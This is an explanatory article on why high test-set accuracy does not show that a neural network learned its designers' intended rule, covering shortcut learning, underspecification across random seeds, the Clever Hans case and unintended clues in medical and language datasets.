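# Whether high in-distribution accuracy shows that a neural network learned the intended solution

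## What a test score measures and what counts as the intended solution

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cow", using many adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers collect examples, each pairing an input with the answer they want, and an automatic procedure changes the weights until the outputs match those answers, so nobody writes the rule by hand. The trained network's mapping from inputs to answers is its decision rule. Engineers usually judge this rule by a single number, the share of new examples the network gets right. Machine learning researchers ask how strongly a high score supports the belief that the network found the rule its designers had in mind, and animal psychologists have asked the same question about animals for more than a century.

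### How the score comes about

Training starts from random weights. The procedure runs a small batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a penalty that grows with the mismatch between the network's outputs and the target answers. It then works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats with the next batch, often for many thousands of rounds. The loss depends only on the network's outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs for different reasons have the same loss.

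A flexible enough network can bring its training loss close to zero by memorising the examples. The textbook chapter *Generalization* in *Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates the problem with two students. Ellie memorises the answers to old exam papers and scores 100% if the questions are repeated, but may freeze when she sees a new one. Irene has a poor memory but is good at spotting patterns, and scores 90% either way. An exam made of old questions would rank them in the wrong order. Engineers therefore split their data at random before training. They train the network on one part, the training set, and score it on the other, the test set. Because the split is random, both sets come from the same source with the same mix of cases, so statisticians say they share a distribution. In-distribution accuracy is the share of the test set that the network answers correctly.

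That number estimates something definite. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical study of machine learning tests, write the error on a test set as

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f is the network, n the number of test examples, xᵢ an input and yᵢ its correct answer. If ℓ equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, accuracy is simply one minus R̂. The quantity that R̂ estimates is the expected error, the average over everything the same source could ever produce. For the estimate to be sound, the test examples must have played no part in making the network, they must be independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and there must be enough of them.

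Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, a well-known collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. With 10,000 test images, the sampling uncertainty is around 0.04 percentage points. If the conditions hold (and years of reusing the same test images put some strain on the independence requirement), we can be confident that such a network will misread roughly 13 in every 10,000 digits from that source. This is a strong result, but it does not extend to house numbers photographed in colour. It also does not show how the network reads a digit, because the calculation uses only the network's outputs. Freiesleben and Zezulka express the general point as M(F) ∧ A → I, where a measurement M of a set of models F supports a further inference I, such as "this network can recognise digits", only together with assumptions A about how well the dataset represents the ability.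 Those assumptions need their own evidence.

### Four nested sets of decision rules

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort decision rules into four sets, each lying inside the one before:

1. All possible rules, most of them useless.
2. Rules that give the right answers on the training set. Some of these fail on new examples from the same source, as Ellie would, and practitioners call that failure overfitting.
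3. Rules that also pass the in-distribution test.
4. The intended solution, the rule the designers wanted, which keeps working when incidental features of the data change.

A shortcut is a rule that passes the in-distribution test but fails once some incidental regularity disappears. The property it relies on is called a shortcut feature, to distinguish it from the intended feature, which the designers wanted the network to use.

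In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a standard network with three fully connected layers to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, were always in the top left or bottom right. A rule such as "answer star whenever there is a white pixel" fails because both kinds of picture contain white pixels. But at least three rules solve both the training set and the in-distribution test: classifying by shape, number of white pixels, or location. The network scored very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its performance fell to random guessing when the stars and moons appeared in other places, because it had learned to classify them by location.

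In *Shortcuts*, a 2020 essay for The Gradient, three of the same researchers stress that location and shape were both valid solutions under the training set-up, so there was no reason to expect the network to settle on shape. An in-distribution test cannot show which rule the network learned, because a rule can pass by being roughly right in the region where most of the data lie. Stars in the top left were outside that region. Underspecification is the general condition in which training can produce many networks that score alike but behave differently elsewhere. To tell the rules apart in this case, Geirhos and colleagues needed an out-of-distribution test, whose examples differ systematically from the training data.

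### Where the intention comes from

Shape is the intended solution to the stars and moons task only because people say so. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the choice is "in the eye of the beholder", though people often have firm expectations about it. People can state those expectations in a word for a toy task, but they mostly cannot formalise them for recognising cows or judging an argument. This is why they use machine learning to estimate the rule from examples.

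Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, describe the same problem from the developer's side. A developer wants a function that turns inputs into the right outputs, and knows fairly well what it should do but much less about how it should do it. Infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and the developer has limited control over which one training produces. Developers often discover part of what they intended only when they see a model violate it.

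Bell and Wang surveyed how researchers decide that a correlation in the data is unwanted and found that few relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers instead applied four working standards. Depending on the standard, a model should use correlations that carry over to unseen data, that are relevant to the task, that a human would use, or that do no social or ethical harm. These standards can conflict. For example, an applicant's sex might reliably predict past hiring decisions, even in unseen data, but the designers of a hiring tool might not want the model to use it.

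### Three claims in one phrase

The sentence "the network learned the intended solution" can mean at least three things, and much disagreement about particular networks comes from confusing these meanings.

The weakest claim, about behaviour, is that the network gives right answers on the inputs that will matter for a particular use. If every future picture has its star in the top right or bottom left, the location rule satisfies this claim. In-distribution accuracy is direct evidence for the behavioural claim only to the extent that the inputs that matter resemble the test set.

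A stronger claim, about features, is that the network's answers depend on the property the designers had in mind, so that replacing a star with a moon in the same spot changes the answer and moving the star does not. If this is true, the network should behave correctly on any input in which the intended feature is still present and recognizable. Correct behaviour alone does not establish that the network uses that feature, as the stars and moons example shows.

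The strongest claim is that the network reaches its answer by the same internal steps as the person or algorithm it is supposed to match. People easily assume this. Geirhos and colleagues describe a "same strategy assumption", the tacit belief that human-like performance implies a human-like method. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls much the same inference the "ascription fallacy" and applies the term to Centaur, a language-model-based system that reproduces human behaviour in psychological tasks. The paper argues that Centaur's success shows at most that it emulates behaviour well across many tasks, not that it does so through the same mental mechanisms as people.

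Procedure needs separate treatment because even a perfect score on every possible input would not show which procedure a network uses. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) demonstrates this mathematically with two small networks, one a four-unit feedback loop and the other a plain chain. For every input, their outputs have the same probability distribution at the delay where the experimenter reads them, so no number of trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

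The procedural claim is also too strict for most purposes. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to treat any departure from the human method as proof that a model lacks real competence. In their example, a model that uses a general algorithm can add even if no person has ever added that way, whereas a model that looks up memorised sums in a table cannot, because it fails on any sum the table lacks. They judge competence by how general and flexible the computation is. Geirhos and colleagues similarly point out that the aim in medicine may be to improve on human performance, in which case copying the human decision rule would not be the intended solution. When people ask whether a network took a shortcut, they are usually asking about the feature claim, and they care about it because of the behavioural claim.

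### Clever Hans

The model for this kind of inquiry is the case of Hans, a horse that the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Von Osten presented Hans as able to read, calculate and keep track of the calendar, giving his answers by tapping a hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. Hans could also answer correctly when other people asked the questions, which seemed to rule out a private code between horse and master.

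In all of Hans's successful performances, the questioner knew the answer. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied this condition in experiments he reports in *Clever Hans* (1907). He showed the horse cards with numerals on them. When the questioner knew the number, 98% of 42 answers were right; when nobody present knew it, 8% of 49 were. For sums, Pfungst and von Osten each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, against 29 of 31 when they knew the total. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right 89% of the time when the questioner was in view and 6% when the questioner was not. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort could not explain the failures.

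The cue was the questioner's posture. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the expected count, they involuntarily jerked their heads up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Changing the questioner had made no difference because each new questioner who got correct answers gave the same cue, much as a random test split contains the same regularities as the training data. Pfungst then showed that he could produce a chosen wrong answer by giving the signals on purpose. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and stayed bent until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results.

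*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) calls the episode a cornerstone of research comparing the minds of different species, and a reminder to rule out other explanations for behaviour that looks clever. The paper extends this warning to AI.

### Morgan's Canon and its limit

In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), C. Lloyd Morgan held that one may not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Geirhos and colleagues adapt this rule, known as Morgan's Canon, to machine learning. They hold that one should never attribute to a high-level ability what shortcut learning can adequately explain.

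Under the maxim, anyone who says that the network recognises shapes must first rule out the simpler explanations. This is sensible advice, because people readily assume a human-like strategy. But the existence of a simpler explanation is not evidence that it is true. Morgan himself wrote that an explanation's simplicity is "no necessary criterion of its truth", and in a later edition he added that the Canon does not rule out the higher interpretation where independent evidence already shows that the higher process occurs in that animal.

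Philosophers also dispute the Canon. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most people now read it as a preference for simple explanations, but which explanation it favors can depend on the kind of simplicity meant, and several philosophers think it hinders research. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, defend Morgan's reasoning but trace it to two premises about evolution, that an organism with a higher faculty must also have the lower one and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. Neither premise has an obvious counterpart in a network trained on labelled pictures. Millière and Rathkopf object that researchers readily doubt whether a good score reflects competence but are slower to consider whether a bad score has an incidental cause, as when a student who knows the material does badly because of exam nerves.

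Before anyone had moved the stars and moons, the Canon would have ruled out concluding that the network used shape. But it could not have shown whether the network used location, counted pixels, or had in fact learned shape. Moving the objects showed that the network used location, because its score fell, whereas a network that counted pixels or used shape would have kept its score.

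## Why the test set cannot tell rival solutions apart

The network in the stars and moons example scored well because location and shape gave the same answer on every test picture. Most real test sets contain at least a few examples on which the rival rules give different answers, but a short calculation shows how little those examples can change the score.

### How far apart two scores can be

Take two decision rules, f and g, and let d be the share of inputs from the training distribution on which they give different answers. Wherever they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those inputs add the same amount to each rule's accuracy. Any gap between the two accuracies must come from the share d. The gap is widest when one rule is right on all of those inputs and the other is wrong on all of them, so

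|accuracy(f) − accuracy(g)| ≤ d

This limit holds only for the distribution on which we measured d. A new distribution could consist entirely of inputs on which f and g disagree. In a yes-or-no task, exactly one of the two rules would be right on each of those inputs, so one could score 100% while the other scored 0%.

Suppose an engineer wants a network to decide whether a photograph contains a cow, and has 10,000 test photographs. In 98% of them, cows and grass are either both present or both absent. The other 200 show one without the other, such as a cow in a barn or an empty meadow. A rule that answers "cow" whenever it detects grass, and "no cow" otherwise, gets 9,800 right. So does a rule that looks for the shape of a cow and errs on 2% of photographs in any setting. On beach photographs that contain no grass, half of them with a cow, the grass rule always answers "no cow" and scores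 50%, while the shape rule still scores 98%.

The 10,000 photographs do contain evidence against the grass rule. An engineer who suspected that the network relied on grass could score it on just the 200 mismatched photographs. The grass rule would get all of them wrong, while the shape rule would get about 98% right if its errors are spread evenly across the test set. But the overall score combines these photographs with the other 9,800, so the engineer would have to suspect grass before knowing to separate them.

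When d is exactly zero, no test set drawn from the training distribution can distinguish the rival solutions. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives an example with strings of zeros and ones. The intended rule accepts any run of zeros followed by an equal number of ones, and the training set contains every string of up to four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 qualify, so a rule that accepts just those two strings makes no mistakes on the training set. It wrongly rejects 000111, but no test on strings of up to four symbols could reveal this.

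### What 10,000 test examples guarantee

The score does support a precise claim about the distribution it came from. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n independent measurements, each between 0 and 1, is likely to fall from the true average. Count each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0, and write Â for the measured accuracy and A for the true accuracy across the source. In the form that the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses, the inequality gives

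P(|Â − A| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε with n = 10,000:

ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n) = √(3.69 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136

The true accuracy therefore lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured one. This margin is much wider than the 0.04 points of sampling uncertainty for the digit-reading networks because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true accuracy, whereas measured accuracy varies less by chance when errors are as rare as theirs. Reusing a test set weakens the guarantee. If engineers try many models on it and keep the best, that model's test error will understate its true error, "sometimes substantially", according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

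For the cow task, we can be confident that either rule's accuracy on photographs from the same source is between 96.6% and 99.4%. A million test photographs would shrink the margin of error from 1.4 to 0.14 percentage points, but the grass rule would still score about 98%. More photographs from the same source only improve the estimate of A.

To draw any conclusion about beach photographs, the engineer needs a further assumption about how different the new photographs can be. For example, if no kind of photograph is more than K times as common in the new setting as in the old one, the error rate can grow by at most a factor of K. Mismatches between grass and cows rose from 2% to 50%, a factor of 25, and the grass rule's error rate grew by the same factor. But the engineer cannot learn K from the test score, because K depends on the new setting. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) similarly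 conclude in *Predicting is not Understanding* that, without additional assumptions, in-distribution performance does not reliably show which trained model will do best elsewhere.

### Underspecification

The rival rules so far have been hypothetical. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) asked whether ordinary training produces such rules. They define the pipeline as everything that turns data into a finished network, including the network's design, the training procedure and the check on held-out examples. Let F be the set of all decision rules that a network of this design could carry out. Let F* be the set of rules in F that the pipeline could return and that have nearly equal, near-optimal expected loss on the training distribution. The pipeline is underspecified if F* contains many rules, much as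 the equation x + y = 10 has many solutions.

Underspecification is harmless if all the rules in F* behave alike wherever people will use the network. Otherwise it is a problem, because a pipeline that checks only in-distribution performance cannot distinguish between these rules and may return a shortcut even though the intended solution is also in F*.

Teney and colleagues deliberately searched for rival solutions by training several networks on the same data, with a penalty that pushed each network to rely on different features from the others. In one task, answering questions about photographs, three of the networks gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data while relying on different visual clues.

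D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which a shortcut improves in-distribution accuracy. In their example, a network that diagnosed skin lesions relied strongly on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. In practice, the network would see lesions before any doctor had marked them, so the intended solution ignores the ink. But a doctor's judgment may reflect information that is not in the photograph, so the most accurate possible model on such data has to use the ink. The intended solution is therefore not in F*, because ignoring the ink lowers accuracy.

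Engineers can in principle steer an underspecified pipeline towards a better rule without losing any in-distribution accuracy, but with the ink they would have to accept a lower score or collect different data. Repeated training may help distinguish the two problems. It should produce the same defect each time if every high-scoring network has to use the shortcut, whereas if the data allow several solutions, small arbitrary changes to training may produce networks with the same score and different defects.

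### Epidemics, genes and photographs

D'Amour and colleagues began with a case simple enough to work out by hand. A standard model of an epidemic divides N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered. The number infected changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

where β is the rate of transmission and D is the average number of days for which a person is infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S is close to N and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early data reveal that difference and little else. For instance, β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 both give growth of about 10% a day. But in the first case about 15% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 1.5%.

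The simulated epidemic followed this model exactly, so errors in the forecasts did not come from using the wrong model. The fitted forecasts matched the early data equally well, but some of their predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude. The forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting procedure started. Epidemiologists address this problem by using outside evidence, such as how long patients carry the virus and how often people meet.

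The next case used real data. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. Because some variants are closely correlated, analysts group them into clusters and keep one representative of each. Which one they keep barely affects accuracy in the population they study. D'Amour and colleagues used data from mostly British participants in the UK Biobank to build 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with different representatives. All 1,000 did about equally well on held-out British participants, but their performance varied far more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. A standard method of choosing representatives did slightly better than the rest for British participants but not for non-British participants.

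D'Amour and colleagues trained neural networks with different random seeds. The seed is a seemingly unimportant number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy on held-out ImageNet photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points across the copies. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, and fine-tuned 30 copies of it, which means training them further on a narrower task. They then gave both groups stress tests, which check for behaviour that ordinary test accuracy does not cover. Some tests used artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs. Another, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

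| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

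The ResNet-50 copies' accuracy varied roughly 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not detectably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. This is good evidence that ImageNet accuracy does not fully determine how a network behaves. However, average accuracy fell by 56 points under pixelation, while the standard deviation across copies was only 2.4 points. Most of the drop was common to all 50 copies, so differences in the random seed explain only a small part of it.

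Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, repeated the comparison with 1,000 smaller networks of the same family and separated real differences in their accuracy from chance differences due to the choice of test images. The standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.034 points on ImageNet's own distribution and 0.257 points on a set of sketches of the same kinds of object. Jordan also used CIFAR-10, a separate collection of small images, to test whether seeds that score well on some test images also score well on others. Among 60,000 fully trained networks, the best scorer on one half of the test set was no better than average on the other half. Retraining many times and keeping the top scorer would therefore improve accuracy by almost nothing, even on new images from the same source.

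### A hundred copies of BERT

The seed can matter much more on a test where rival rules give different answers. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples.

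Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out examples from MNLI, their training dataset. On average, two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of these examples. By the disagreement bound, the accuracies of a typical pair could differ by at most 6.9 points. The largest difference between any two copies was 1.2 points.

McCoy and colleagues then used sentence pairs on which a particular shortcut fails, that of assuming a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", though the words are the same. On these swapped pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% with a mean of 19%, where guessing would give 50%. On pairs that added a distracting phrase such as "behind the manager", accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023)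 describes two groups among the copies, one that used sentence structure with some success and one that treated a sentence more or less as an unordered bag of words.

Even the best copies were far from mastering the swapped pairs, so the experiment does not show that changing the seed can produce the intended solution. The seed hardly affected results on passives, such as judging whether "The senators were helped by the managers" implies "The senators helped the managers". No copy scored above 4% on these, so consistent behaviour across seeds can mean that every run learned the same wrong rule.

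D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in how strongly a network uses a known shortcut. They pretrained a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The networks' ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers also measured how strongly each network associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

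Artificial tasks, in which researchers know exactly which rules fit the data, can separate rival solutions more cleanly. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of brackets. The training strings fitted two rules equally well. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires proper nesting. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy in distribution. On strings such as "())(", where the counts match but the nesting is wrong, some networks followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. The networks also differed in depth and other settings, but among those with two or three layers, the random seed affected which rule they followed.

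A small third group of networks classified the new strings by whether the first bracket was an opening one. They could not have used that rule in distribution, where it misclassifies half of the negative examples, so they had apparently learned to suppress it on familiar strings only. A network can therefore follow one rule on the kind of data engineers test and another elsewhere, which makes the in-distribution score even less informative.

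Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, saw the same kind of split in a grammar task with 50 seeds. They trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples where moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one gave the right answer. Every run scored 100% in distribution. For some mixtures of training sentences, the runs that stabilized scored close to either 0% or 100% on sentences that separate the two rules. Averages and single runs both hide this pattern. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) points out that when outcomes split into successes and failures, a single seed or the mean of a few will probably reflect the more common outcome.

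### Repeats with newer and larger models

Pretraining a large language model many times is expensive, so the most thorough repeats still use small models. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small Transformers that differed only in their seeds. The networks learned facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never saw coordinates. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network to work out angles between lines joining cities. Each problem used four cities, either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The median accuracy on new problems of this kind was 89%. On problems that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 networks reached 30%.

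The in-distribution score had a correlation of 0.51 with accuracy on the mixed problems, but many networks with high scores failed on those problems, so a high score was not enough to identify the few that succeeded. The task was learnable, since accuracy on mixed problems rose from 17% to 90% when Yang and Park fed the cities' true coordinates into the network in a separately built version of the experiment.

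Evidence from ordinary language models is more reassuring. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million weights. Benchmark accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, except in two runs at the largest size, where training had been unstable. The runs agreed only moderately on individual answers, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so their similar scores came partly from getting different questions right. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models trained from different seeds grow more alike in their word predictions late in training, while smaller ones do not.

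The seed also made a modest difference in three fine-tuning runs reported in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026). The runs trained Qwen3-14B, a model with about 14 billion parameters, on worked mathematics solutions. At the end of training, the standard deviation across runs was 0.2 points on a mathematics benchmark and between 0.4 and 1.6 points on tests of general knowledge, science and following instructions. But three runs from one pretrained model are a small sample, and none of these benchmarks distinguishes between two specific rules as the swapped sentences did.

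Variety in the training data may help too. In *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets whose training examples come from several sources, such as different hospitals, performance varied only slightly more on new sources than on the training sources. Excluding two datasets that measure performance on small subgroups, the average standard deviation was 2.6 points out of distribution and 2.0 points in distribution.

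The problem persisted in larger models when *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) studied reward models, which learn from human preferences to rate a language model's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. The researchers pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each copy five times. For any one task and size, the 25 resulting reward models had nearly the same in-distribution accuracy. At the largest size, for example, their mean accuracy at picking the summary that people preferred was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 new summaries, they disagreed more than half the time at every size.

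Eisenstein and colleagues then combined the ratings of five reward models, expecting the others to offset the errors of any one. This worked better than using a single model, especially when the five came from different pretraining runs. It did not help where all five made the same mistake. In one case, every model gave a good rating to a long-winded reply that did not answer the question.

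## How unintended clues get into the data

When every copy of a network makes the same mistake, their shared training data is one likely cause. A feature can serve as a shortcut only if it predicts the right answer in the training set and the network can extract it from the input. Such features can get into the data without anyone planning it. Some things occur together in the world, different machines or hospitals may supply different kinds of examples, the people who write or label the examples have habits, and whoever assembles the collection may choose an unrepresentative sample. A random split then puts the same regularity in the test set, where it raises the score.

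### The machine or hospital behind the image

A photoacoustic scanner sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound that tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied calf images from 295 people. Of these people, 153 had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. The images came from two scanners of the same model.

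One scanner had several broken sensors, and in the other every eighth sensor responded slightly early. Bender and colleagues corrected for these and other known differences, then trained networks to identify which scanner had produced an image. The networks reached an AUROC of 1.0, which is perfect separation. AUROC is the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Networks given only patches 3 millimetres square, about 1% of the image, still reached 0.98 when the patches included all six wavelengths of light.

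A network that can recognise the scanner isn't misled by it if scanner and disease are uncorrelated. Bender and colleagues therefore built training sets with chosen levels of correlation between the two. If each scanner supplies half the images and half the people are ill, a correlation of 0.5 means that 75% of the people on one scanner are ill and 25% of those on the other. Networks trained at a correlation of 0.5 detected the disease well when the correlation in the test images was the same or stronger. They got steadily worse as the test correlation weakened and then reversed, because they tended to classify people as ill on one scanner and healthy on the other. This bias was already visible at a training correlation of 0.25, and at 1 the predictions depended only on the scanner. Networks trained without any correlation scored about the same on every test set.

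The researchers created these correlations deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often they occur in real studies. They could easily arise by accident, for instance if one hospital scans mostly patients and another mostly healthy volunteers. The two scanners were also different versions of the same model, so identical machines might be harder to tell apart.

The hospital where a chest X-ray was taken can be correlated with whether the image is labelled as pneumonia. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, where about 34% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% were. A network could identify the source of an X-ray more than 99.9% of the time, and ranking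 the X-rays by source alone gives an AUROC of about 0.86. The pneumonia network scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but only about 0.82 on X-rays from a third hospital system.

In materials science, two networks with similar scores used different parts of the X-ray patterns they analyzed. Redad Mehdi and collaborators at Case Western Reserve University compared networks that estimate the amounts of two crystal phases in a titanium alloy from X-ray diffraction patterns, which record how crystals scatter X-rays. According to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*, a news report from October 2026, both networks had first trained on ordinary photographs, and one had also trained on simulated diffraction patterns. The researchers then fine-tuned both on 250 real patterns.

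Both networks were highly accurate on conventional tests. But robustness tests and attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence the output, indicated that the network trained without the simulated patterns relied on background texture and pixel noise. The other relied on Bragg reflections, the features of a pattern that come from the crystal structure. It is unclear why noise would correlate with an alloy's composition, but patterns recorded in the same session may have shared both a noise level and a similar composition.

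*Phase Identification in Synchrotron X-ray Diffraction Patterns of Ti–6Al–4V* had earlier credited networks with "a remarkable level of reliability" on this alloy in its 2024 abstract. The new comparison shows that accuracy on conventional tests would not have ruled out reliance on noise, though it does not show that those earlier networks relied on it.

### What occurs together in the world

Cows spend much of their time on grass, so grass predicts cows even in a carefully collected set of photos. Medical data contains many such correlations. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a drain in an X-ray is a good sign of a collapsed lung. But a network that looks for drains will miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

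*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) examines a less visible case, in a dataset of 5,201 short, annotated passages from doctors' notes. Each passage surrounds a phrase that may stigmatise a patient, such as "the patient claims to". The model has to judge what the phrase implies about, for instance, the patient's honesty or willingness to follow treatment. Some phrases are harmless in context, as when "claims" refers to insurance.

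The researchers measured how much the patient's race, the patient's sex and the doctor's specialty each reveal about the right answer. Specialty revealed the most in two of the three tasks, compliance with treatment and appearance or demeanour. A model could therefore do better than chance by recognising the vocabulary of surgery or obstetrics, without using the doctor's description of the patient.

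Specialty also overlaps with race and sex. In this dataset, all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. Removing race and sex from the records would not stop a model from treating these groups differently, because it could still detect the specialty.

### The habits of writers and labellers

People who write multiple-choice questions have to invent wrong answers, which may differ in style from the right one. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish test for models that take both images and text, cites evidence that language models can often choose the right option without seeing the question.

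The classic case is natural language inference, the task on which McCoy and colleagues compared their hundred copies of BERT. The model is given a premise and a hypothesis and must classify the hypothesis as implied by the premise, contradicted by it, or neither. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers gave paid workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. Workers often wrote contradictions by simply negating something, and implied hypotheses by making the caption vaguer, for example by changing a particular place to "outdoors".

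Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% right on SNLI and about 53% on MNLI, while always giving the most common answer gets roughly a third right on either dataset. The task is to judge whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, which requires reading both, so the classifier must have used clues in the wording of the hypotheses. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) repeated the check on ten datasets and did better than always giving the most common answer on six.

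*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) describes an unintended clue in a reasoning task and a test with the clue removed. In the original task, a model sees a claim and a reason, and must choose which of two assumptions connects them. BERT's best run scored 77%, close to the 80% scored by people without training in the task. But the word "not" often appeared in only one of the two assumptions, and in those cases the assumption containing it was right 61% of the time.

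Niven and Kao added a copy of each question in which they negated the claim and swapped the right and wrong assumptions. Each assumption was now right once and wrong once, so a model couldn't tell which was right from the assumption's words alone. After training on this balanced data, BERT averaged about 50%, the same as guessing, and its best run reached 53%. Its earlier success had therefore depended heavily on cue words, although a larger model or more training data might still have produced the intended solution.

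Experts also leave clues, such as the surgical ink marks that doctors draw around skin lesions. One skin-cancer system produced 40% more false positives on images with clinicians' marks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*.

### What gets into the collection

The same article describes a skin dataset that combined images from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The clinics used different cameras, and the cancer clinic often placed a ruler beside a tumour to track its growth. Each clinic's images might be good on their own, but in the combined dataset, image quality and rulers predicted cancer because most of the cancers came from one clinic.

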